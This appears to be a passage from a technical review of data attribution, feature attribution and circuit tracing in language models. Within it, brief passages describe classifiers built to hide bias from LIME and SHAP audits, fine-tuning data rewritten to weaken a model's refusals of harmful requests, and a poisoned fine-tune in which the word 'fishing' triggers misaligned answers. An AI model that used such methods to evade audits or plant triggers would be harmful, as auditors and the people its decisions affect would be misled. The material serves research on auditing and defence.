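Researchers can check attribution scores by testing whether they predict the effect of removing training examples. They remove one example or a random group, retrain the model, and compare the resulting change with the prediction. They usually measure the match by rank correlation, where 1 means the method ranked the effects in exactly the right order.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, used this check to find out why trajectory methods go wrong. The biggest correctable error came from earlier methods' assumption that models were trained with plain gradient descent rather than AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. They derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with the true effect of leaving an example out of a single update.

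| Model | Learning rate | Correlation assuming plain gradient descent | Correlation with the AdamW version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The correction improved the estimates in every case, but they were still much worse at higher learning rates. Each training step adds a small error that grows with the learning rate, so examples from early in a long run are the hardest to score.

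Liu and colleagues report a similarly high correlation of 0.845 for GPT-2. They trained on 512 short passages in batches of 32, which is only 16 updates. These results show that the mathematics can work over short stretches of training, but they are little evidence that it works for a document the model read hundreds of thousands of updates before training ended.

The other check is retrieval. Researchers take examples they know support an output, such as documents that state a fact, and test whether a method ranks them near the top. Precision is the share of top-ranked examples that are correct, and recall is the share of correct examples that the method found.

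A method can estimate leave-one-out effects perfectly and still fail a retrieval test. If a model read a fact in fifty documents, removing any one of them may change nothing, so the method could give each document a score of zero. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the data that shaped a behaviour, from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support what the model said. A document that states a fact corroborates the model's answer whether or not it affected the model.

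### Tests with a known source

To test whether influential examples have the property they should have, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of several grammatical patterns, they removed the sentences containing it and trained another model on the rest. They did the same with sentences that supported particular facts. They kept the test questions that the model trained on all the data got right and the model trained on the filtered data got wrong, since the removed sentences had presumably made the difference.

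Each grammar question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

| What the model had learned | Best precision of an influence method | Keyword search (BM25) |
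|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% | Worse |
| "Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Worse |
| "The boy hurt himself", but not "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, in a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

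K-FAC was the most reliable of the three influence methods tested, and gradient similarity was the weakest. Many of K-FAC's apparent mistakes on the grammar questions were sentences with related grammar. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". So even with a measured precision of 30%, more than 30% of the selected sentences may have been relevant.

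The results for facts were harder to interpret. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connected, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Ranking the partial matches so highly could be an error, or it could reflect how the model learned, since a model trained on many sentences about Paris may become more likely to give it as an answer to questions about capitals. The high scores of fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." were clearly artefacts. The researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a name more weight when little else surrounds it.

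Removing the supporting sentences had surprisingly little effect on the model's recall of facts. The Wikipedia model answered 20.5% of the questions that its training data supported, and the filtered model still answered 17.3%. Some answers improved, for example because "Warsaw" was gone from the data and no longer interfered with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. If a model can often give a fact without having trained on the sentences that support it, no ranking of those sentences can fully explain how the model learned the fact.

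The experiment used one architecture and one random seed, and the largest model was small by current standards. The ranking also relied on a matched wrong answer for comparison. Without it, the influence methods did about as well on facts and on two of the grammatical patterns, but worse on "himself" and "anymore". Someone investigating a strange paragraph from a chatbot may have no matched version to compare it with.

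### Why the right document can rank low

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, used invented facts so that they would know where the model had learned each one. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on documents describing made-up functions, each of which always returned the same value. The model could only have learned a function's value from that function's documents. They then asked the model for a function's output in a format that appeared in none of those documents, and tested whether each attribution method could find the documents.

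The gradient-based methods did worse when more documents described the same function. One of them, TRAK, recovered about 90% of the correct documents when each function had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. Another, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding distractors, documents that looked like the test question but described an irrelevant function, reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. In a second task, where the model learned invented rules for sorting objects, none of the gradient-based methods recovered more than 32%.

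These failures had a common cause. In a typical document, only a few tokens stated the value of the function, and the methods averaged their scores with those of all the other tokens. The usual loss made this worse. If the model gives a token the probability p, the usual loss is −log p, and its gradient is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)]).

The expression on the right contains an alternative loss, the negative log-odds. When the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the usual gradient is only 1% as large as the gradient of this alternative. The tokens that state a fact therefore contribute less to the score as the model learns to predict them more confidently. This would also help to explain why repetition does so much damage, since a model trained on a fact 50 times is likely to predict it confidently.

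Yu and colleagues therefore switched to the alternative loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with distractors, gradient similarity had recovered 1% of the correct documents. Either change alone raised this to 30–35%, and both together raised it to 100%. Across six methods, the average improvement ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points.

The improvement is large, but the test suits the method unusually well. Every answer was a single token, and a few words in each document stated the answer outright. In the sorting task, the evidence was spread over more tokens, and the best number of tokens to count was higher. Someone tracing a tendency to flatter users would have no obvious way to choose that number, and the relevant evidence might be spread through every sentence.

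### Keyword search and disagreement between methods

Keyword search did well throughout Yu and colleagues' experiment because each function had a unique name that appeared in both the question and the right documents. It was also perfect on "himself" in the grammar tests, where the two versions differed only in a word that the relevant training sentences contained. Before 2026, other researchers had found that it could beat influence methods at finding documents that state a fact, although it did worse on another benchmark.

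Keyword search does badly when the wording of the question doesn't identify the source. In the grammar tests, "There are few cars" shares ordinary words with many irrelevant sentences. Its poor result on facts is partly due to the test design, because comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the name of the country to search for. Keyword search improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct version alone. It could not have traced a preference for owls to lists of numbers, since nothing in the lists refers to owls.

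These patterns suggest starting with a keyword search, which takes little compute. If it finds a distinctive phrase or name, that may be enough to identify a likely source. A method that needs more compute is worth trying when the behaviour is a style or habit that isn't tied to particular words.

Different methods select different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. Some methods used gradients, some used the model's internal states, some used similarity as measured by a separate model, and the rest used shared words. For each model, every method scored the same 1,000 training documents.

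Rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with rankings from similarity of meaning. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Predictions were reliably more than 75% accurate only between methods of the same kind. Between different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used similarity of meaning.

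Some of the disagreement had identifiable causes. Keyword search often matched documents because they shared instructions or a template. Methods using gradients or internal states tended to group examples by what the assistant did, so a refusal to help with something dangerous could appear next to a statement about when the model's knowledge ends.

The study did not retrain any models without the selected documents, so it can't show which method was right. It does show that an investigator could trace a behaviour to different documents by changing the method. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports a preferred conclusion.

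### Deleting and rewriting influential examples

If influence scores identify the cause of a behaviour, removing the highest-scoring examples should weaken it. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), using four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world.

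They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples and selected the 2.5% that should most strengthen abstention and the 2.5% that should most weaken it. Then they retrained each model several times from the same starting point, with the examples in the same order. In each run they deleted a selected group, doubled its weight, or kept its questions but replaced the answers. They made the same changes to randomly chosen examples for comparison.

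Deleting or doubling the examples had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction, and trying other weights didn't help. Rewriting their answers worked much better. Abstention rose when the new answers declined to respond and fell when they attempted a response. These effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

The largest model's refusals of harmful requests showed a similar pattern. Its score on HarmBench, a safety test, was 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly taught it to refuse lowered the score to 0.825, but deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. Rewriting the selected examples to comply with harmful requests lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. Selection made less difference on another safety test, where the score was 0.334 after rewriting the selected examples and 0.346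 after rewriting random ones.

Rewriting changes a model effectively, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the original behaviour. The new answers teach the model something the old ones did not, so the effect of adding them doesn't measure what the old ones had taught. Matlin and colleagues make the more general point that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing it are different interventions, and that a good estimate for one "does not license another".

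Deletion does work in some cases. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents for an existing benchmark of facts and retrained the model. With the usual loss, the largest removal chosen by EK-FAC reduced accuracy by 30%, and their two changes increased the reduction to 46%. For TRAK, the change of loss alone increased the reduction from 8% to 40%. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports a smaller practical benefit. Using influence scores to filter noisy human preferences before training a reward model, which scores outputs for reinforcement learning, raised accuracy by 1.5%.

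Toxic language seems to lie between a fact and a general habit. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a model with 160 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of web text. Removing the 10% of documents that EK-FAC ranked as most responsible for toxic output reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

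Coalson and colleagues did much better by looking for short toxic passages within documents. They corrected the scores for words that were also common in harmless text, then discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level in models of up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that most of the evidence can come from a few tokens, and it suggests that removing whole documents was often too crude a test. But the larger models were trained on the same text as the small one, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work as well on a new collection of text.

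The contrast between facts and abstention may arise because only a limited number of documents can teach a model an obscure fact, whereas thousands of ordinary conversations can teach it when to decline a question. Deleting 2.5% of those conversations leaves plenty of others that teach the same thing. The weak results could also come from errors in the scores. Separating the two explanations would require retraining on many different subsets, which influence functions were meant to avoid.

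### Working without the training data

All these methods need the training data, and most also need the weights. Users of commercial chatbots have neither. The developers of some models, such as OLMo, publish both, so anyone with enough computing power can score the training examples. For these models, OLMoTrace is a quick first check. A match between the model's output and a training document shows that the model could have learned the passage there. A long, unusual match is better evidence than a common phrase, but it still doesn't show what the model would have said if it hadn't been trained on that document.

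For a closed model, an outsider can search the public web for likely sources. If the model repeats an unusual error about mushrooms, and the search finds that error on only one old website, that website is a plausible source. But the developer may never have collected it, or may have collected a later page that copied it.

An outsider can also test a suspicion by fine-tuning one copy of an open model on the suspected text and another on a corrected version. If only the first copy makes the error, the text can cause it. This doesn't prove that the text caused the error in the commercial model, which started from different weights and learned from much other data. In the experiments with insecure code, for instance, the same examples made some models misaligned and left others almost unchanged.

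Only the developer can test the commercial model's own training, so an outsider may help most by requesting a specific test. They could name the suspected documents and ask the developer to retrain without them, or to repeat just the relevant fine-tuning stage if a full run would cost too much. They should also ask the developer to compare the result with removing the same number of random documents, since random deletion had the larger effect in Luo and colleagues' safety experiment. If the developer offers influence scores instead, it should choose the method before seeing the results.

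## Explaining one decision by its inputs

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output. It needs no training records, and some versions require only sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. An outside observer can therefore use it to investigate which of an applicant's details, or which words in a prompt, affected a decision.

### LIME, SHAP and gradient maps

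LIME fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier. To explain how a model classified a piece of text, the software makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and has the model classify each copy. It then looks for a short list of words whose scores, added together, best reproduce the model's answers. In symbols, it chooses the simple model g with the lowest value of

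Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²,

where f(z) is the original model's output for the altered copy z, z′ records which words that copy kept, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. For a photograph, the software greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

The scores may be wrong if the model's behaviour near the case is too irregular for a simple sum to describe. They also cover only the parts of the input that the user chose. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no list of patches can explain because every patch is sepia.

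SHAP calculates Shapley values for the parts, or features, of an input instead of for the causes of a behaviour. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) starts from a base value, which is the model's average output when nothing is known about the input. The features' Shapley values add up to the difference between this base value and the model's actual output. An input with 30 features has more than a billion combinations of features, so the software usually tests only a sample.

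Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if each number in the input changed slightly. For a photograph, plotting this for every pixel gives a picture called a saliency map. The calculation normally requires the model's weights. It can miss an important feature if the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

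Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

The scores then sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the two outputs. The baseline represents the absence of the features, and for photographs it is often a black image.

### How the comparison changes the scores

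Suppose a bank's model approves a loan (output 1) if the applicant has both a steady income and a clean credit record, and otherwise refuses it (output 0). One applicant has both and gets the loan.

If we compare her with somebody who has neither, the first condition we add changes nothing, and the second changes the output from 0 to 1. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each condition a Shapley score of 0.5. If we compare her instead with somebody who has a steady income but not a clean record, income scores 0 because the two people do not differ in it, and the credit record scores 1. SHAP would typically compare her with a whole population. The last row of the table does this, assuming that 80% of applicants have a steady income, 50% have a clean record, and the two are unrelated.

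| Compared with | Steady income | Clean record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody with neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Somebody with a steady income only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The average applicant | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

All three rows correctly describe the same decision by the same model. The total in the last row is only 0.6 because the model already approves 40% of applicants. In that row, the clean record scores three times as much as the income because it is rarer. A bank that wanted to play down the role of credit records could truthfully publish the first row.

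LIME also gives each condition 0.5 if we compare her with somebody who has neither and weight all four combinations equally. But its simple model predicts 0.75 for her instead of 1, because no sum of separate scores can exactly reproduce a rule that requires both conditions.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tables of data rarely have a neutral baseline to compare an input with, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median as the baseline can fundamentally change the scores. Methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller number, while the Shapley value gives each number half. They call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

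SHAP can also give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, if that feature is related to one it does use. Suppose a model outputs 1 for applicants with a steady income and 0 for everyone else. Half of all applicants have a steady income, and the same half have a long tenancy. Learning that an applicant has a long tenancy then raises the model's expected output. For an applicant with both, SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it would score income and tenancy 0.25 each. Their usual shortcut, which treats features as unrelated, would give income 0.5 and tenancy 0.

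Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP on the grounds that the Shapley value is unique. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that people apply the Shapley value in so many ways, with such different results, that its uniqueness means little. Anyone who reports a score should therefore also report what the input was compared with and how the software handled missing features.

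### Maps that barely depend on the model

A saliency map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks like a good explanation of why a model recognised a bird. In an influential early paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, and compared the maps before and after.

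Maps of plain gradients changed substantially, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing gradients back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. With integrated gradients, the bird's shape stayed visible long after the pattern of positive and negative scores had stopped resembling the original.

The researchers also trained models on randomly shuffled labels. A model can memorise such labels but can't learn anything general from them. On these models, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that draws outlines without using any model.

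*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the modified test, so its earlier failure may have been partly due to the choice of images. Even so, anyone judging the original maps by eye could have mistaken a bird's outline for an explanation of the model.

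### Explanations that hide a bias

An organisation may also want its model's explanations to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminated by race or gender in real cases but looked harmless when an auditor used LIME or SHAP. They tested the simplest version of the attack on a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida. LIME ranked an irrelevant feature above race for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84%.

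SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. When the attack used two irrelevant features, its success rate in removing race from first place fell to 67%. The researchers attribute this to the requirement that SHAP's scores add up to a fixed total.

An explanation that shows no bias is therefore poor evidence of fairness when the model's owner had a reason to hide something. An auditor could still catch such a classifier by comparing its decisions about real people of different races, because those decisions remained biased.

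### What the impossibility theorems show

An attribution score may not answer the question people are asking, even when the owner is honest and the method depends on the model. A rejected applicant usually wants to know what would happen if she changed something, such as her income. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether attribution scores can answer such questions.

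Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Linear here means that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

A model with income as its only feature shows the problem. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline, an income of zero, and 0.6 at the applicant's income. One model's output might rise steadily with income. Another's might rise to 0.8 at a lower income and already be falling when it reaches hers. Completeness requires both models to give her income a score of 0.6, even though earning more would help her under the first and hurt her under the second.

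Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of features. Given any behaviour of a model near the applicant, they can adjust how it behaves further away to produce whatever score they like. To state the result, imagine somebody who reads the score and decides between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of a correct decision under each behaviour, in the worst case. The theorem shows that

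specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. The baseline must include cases outside the range in question. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to pair any local behaviour with almost any behaviour elsewhere, which holds for neural networks of reasonable size but not for purely linear models. "Worst case" means that the rule for reading scores must work for every model in the set, but training on real data might produce only models for which the scores are more informative.

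The researchers therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether each method's feature scores could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

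Gradients have an advantage here because they measure exactly how the output responds to a very small change in the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend altering the input many times and recording the output each time. Anyone who knows the steepest slope the model can have can calculate how many alterations are enough. In one of their examples, about 20,000 are enough to detect whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels where a watermark appears, more than 90% of the time and with no false alarms. That is practical for many models, although the number of alterations grows exponentially with the number of features.

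When two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on them to different degrees. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to another, and complete all at once. An applicant could therefore get a different main reason for her rejection after the bank retrained its model on the same data.

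Agreement among several methods is not reassuring either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the conditions researchers usually impose tend to produce similar scores, so two methods may agree because they share assumptions.

### Scoring the words in a prompt

Language models add a difficulty because each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. A fact in the prompt may affect an answer only through an intermediate step in the model's written reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore also traces the prompt's influence through the text the model has already generated. On two sets of questions, this method did better than scoring the prompt directly in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average improvement was 16%.

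Those figures come from tests of faithfulness, meaning whether the scores reflect what the model does. Researchers typically remove or alter the words with the highest scores and measure how much the output changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that a method can get a better result just because its altered prompts keep more of the original information, so the paper compares methods only when they keep the same proportion. Several definitions of faithfulness also conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that if the test is whether scores sum to the right total, complete methods pass trivially, because their scores sum to that total by definition.

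Even when attribution scores are correct, deleting the highest-scoring words from a prompt may have little effect on the output. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that deleting the sentences credited with an output had only a limited effect on it, because models can write plausible text from what they learned in training. For example, if a prompt gives a famous person's birthplace and the model also learned it in pretraining, deleting that sentence may not change the model's answer.

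Recent work has also found it easier to identify which features affect a model's output than to tell whether they raise or lower it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model and compared the scores with the effects of changing those features. The scores correlated at about 0.26 with the size of the effects, but hardly at all with their direction. This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' warning that a positive score does not imply that increasing a feature will increase the output.

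### Narrow questions and simpler models

Feature attribution can still be useful despite these results. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was correct on 94% of posts it had not seen, but LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing that word were about atheism. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, the classifier was correct only 57.3% of the time.

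People recruited online who had no expertise in machine learning could usually tell from the explanations that a second classifier, trained without many of these words, would work better on the websites. It did, with 69.0% accuracy, although it scored lower on the original posts. LIME was useful here because they were asking a narrow question, whether the model relied on words unrelated to religion, and the answer could be checked by removing those words and retraining.

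Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that when much is at stake, developers should build models people can understand directly, because explaining opaque models after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice. If the bank published its two-condition rule, an applicant could see what she had to change without a score or a baseline. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed standard that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. According to the paper, such a rule would probably rarely, if ever, allow a black box.

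Some arguments against Rudin's position are older than her paper. Lundberg and Lee observe that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a method that works on any model because many of the best classifiers are not interpretable. They add that even a simple formula becomes incomprehensible when it has hundreds or thousands of features. Slack and colleagues cite research showing that bias can be hard to detect even in a completely transparent model, because a permitted feature may be correlated with a forbidden one. Rudin's case seems strongest for decisions such as loan approvals, which may depend on a few dozen meaningful features. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because nobody has a short rule that can replace one.

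*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to bring some of the benefit to language models by changing how they are built. Most attribution methods test a model on altered inputs unlike its training data, so its reaction may reveal little about its normal behaviour. The paper counts an explanation as faithful only if it correctly predicts the effects of the alterations and the model was trained to handle such alterations.

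### Why the model learned to respond that way

Even a perfect explanation of which inputs led to a decision would not explain where the behaviour came from. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 12 mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 25 mentioned it, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

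The students had learned that the model responded to snow, but not why. It did so because the researchers had trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. LIME would have highlighted the same snow if the photographs had come from a careless web search, or if a supplier had cropped a balanced collection badly.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on recipes that included poisonous fish dishes. An outside observer could discover that the word "fishing" set off the model's misaligned answers by changing one word of a prompt at a time. They would need to see the fine-tuning data to connect that word with the recipes.

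## Reading the model's internal workings

Someone who has the model's weights can go beyond knowing that the word "fishing" sets off misaligned answers and study how it does so. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, researchers have found parts of models that recognise a place, copy a name or hold a rhyme for the next line of a poem. Finding such a part helps to explain which mechanism produced an output, but it usually takes a different experiment to find out what put the mechanism there.

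### Neurons, features and interventions

As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process the information at each token separately. The model's individual units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because each one typically responds to many unrelated things.

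The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. Training could give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees from the others: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is present at a time, the direction shows which one it is, although the first neuron helps represent all three. Researchers call a direction with its own meaning a feature.

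A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that searches for features. It turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature values a, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b), x̂ = W_dec a.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the numbers b so as to lower

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ.

The first term is large when the reconstruction is poor, and the second is large when many features are active at once, so the network learns to describe each input with only a few features. A researcher then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature, for example as "Texas".

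The label is an interpretation, and even a correct one shows only that the feature is active when Texas comes up. To find out whether the feature affects the answer, researchers intervene while the model is running. They can set the feature to zero, or strengthen or reverse it by adding a multiple of its direction v to the activations h:

h ← h + αv.

If the answer changes, the feature has a counterfactual effect on it.

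### One circuit from prompt to intervention

A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how an 18-layer language model completes an acronym. They gave it the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". They had invented the name, so the model had to work out the acronym.

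The researchers first built a replacement model, in which features replace the original model's MLP neurons. They obtained the features by training a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest version for this model had 10 million features. On a test set that left out easy predictions, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's half the time.

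That isn't close enough to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference between the two models. They also fix the replacement's attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between tokens, to match the original's. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may compute it differently.

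The next step is to draw a graph of the computation. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the link from feature s to feature t is

aₛ × w(s→t),

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the weight between them. If a "Digital" feature has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.5, it contributes 1 to the feature it feeds. These contributions add up exactly because the attention patterns are fixed. A feature becomes active only above a threshold, however, so two inputs may still both be necessary, like the reward and the reused answers in the earlier example.

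In the acronym graph, the main paths started at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each led to features for writing its first letter in the right position, which led to features for writing "DAG". Other features indicated that the text was inside an acronym and that the N had already been written. "National" had little influence, perhaps because it mainly affects attention, which the method doesn't explain.

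Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links, so the researchers prune it. They ignore whether each link is positive or negative, scale the links into each node so that they sum to 1, and put them in a matrix M. The total influence of one node on another, along paths of every length, is then

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I.

They keep the nodes and links with the most influence on the output. This usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand. For example, three features responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered for this prompt.

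The analysis so far describes the replacement model, so the last step is to intervene in the original. The researchers reversed the sign of every feature in a group and measured the effect further along in the model. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for writing "DA", as the graph predicted. The test is fairly coarse because they changed whole groups at once, kept the attention patterns fixed, and chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect on the output.

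*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A graph of the model's computation suggested that it first identified Texas and then its capital, while also using a more direct route. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features that they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing features can weaken an answer simply by damaging the computation, but damage alone would be unlikely to produce California's capital.

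The experiment is good evidence about how the model got from Dallas to Austin, but it doesn't indicate whether the model learned the capital of Texas from an encyclopedia, a school quiz or thousands of news reports.

### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from those successes, and they believe that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

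Some of the loss comes from the replacement model, whose largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a graph, the missing part appears as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and can't be interpreted. In one of the example graphs in *Circuit Tracing*, 61% of the influence on the output came through paths from the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. The loss is greater with unusual inputs. When somebody disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words.

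Fixing the attention patterns hides other steps. Haiku chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph linked this answer to a feature that was active on the correct option, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct.

A graph also normally leaves out inactive features, though a feature's inactivity is sometimes the explanation. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that lead it to say it can't answer, and other features suppress them when it recognises a name. To explain why Haiku invented an answer, an investigator may need to find out what suppressed the "can't answer" features.

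Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of removing the first. Making the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement had similar effects one layer later, but the effects differed increasingly in the layers after that. A link between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of links.

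### Several explanations of the same behaviour

Better tools could reduce these gaps, but they might still not lead to a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to search almost completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this with simpler operations:

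(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

Both give the same answer for every input, so only the inside of the network could show which one it uses, if either.

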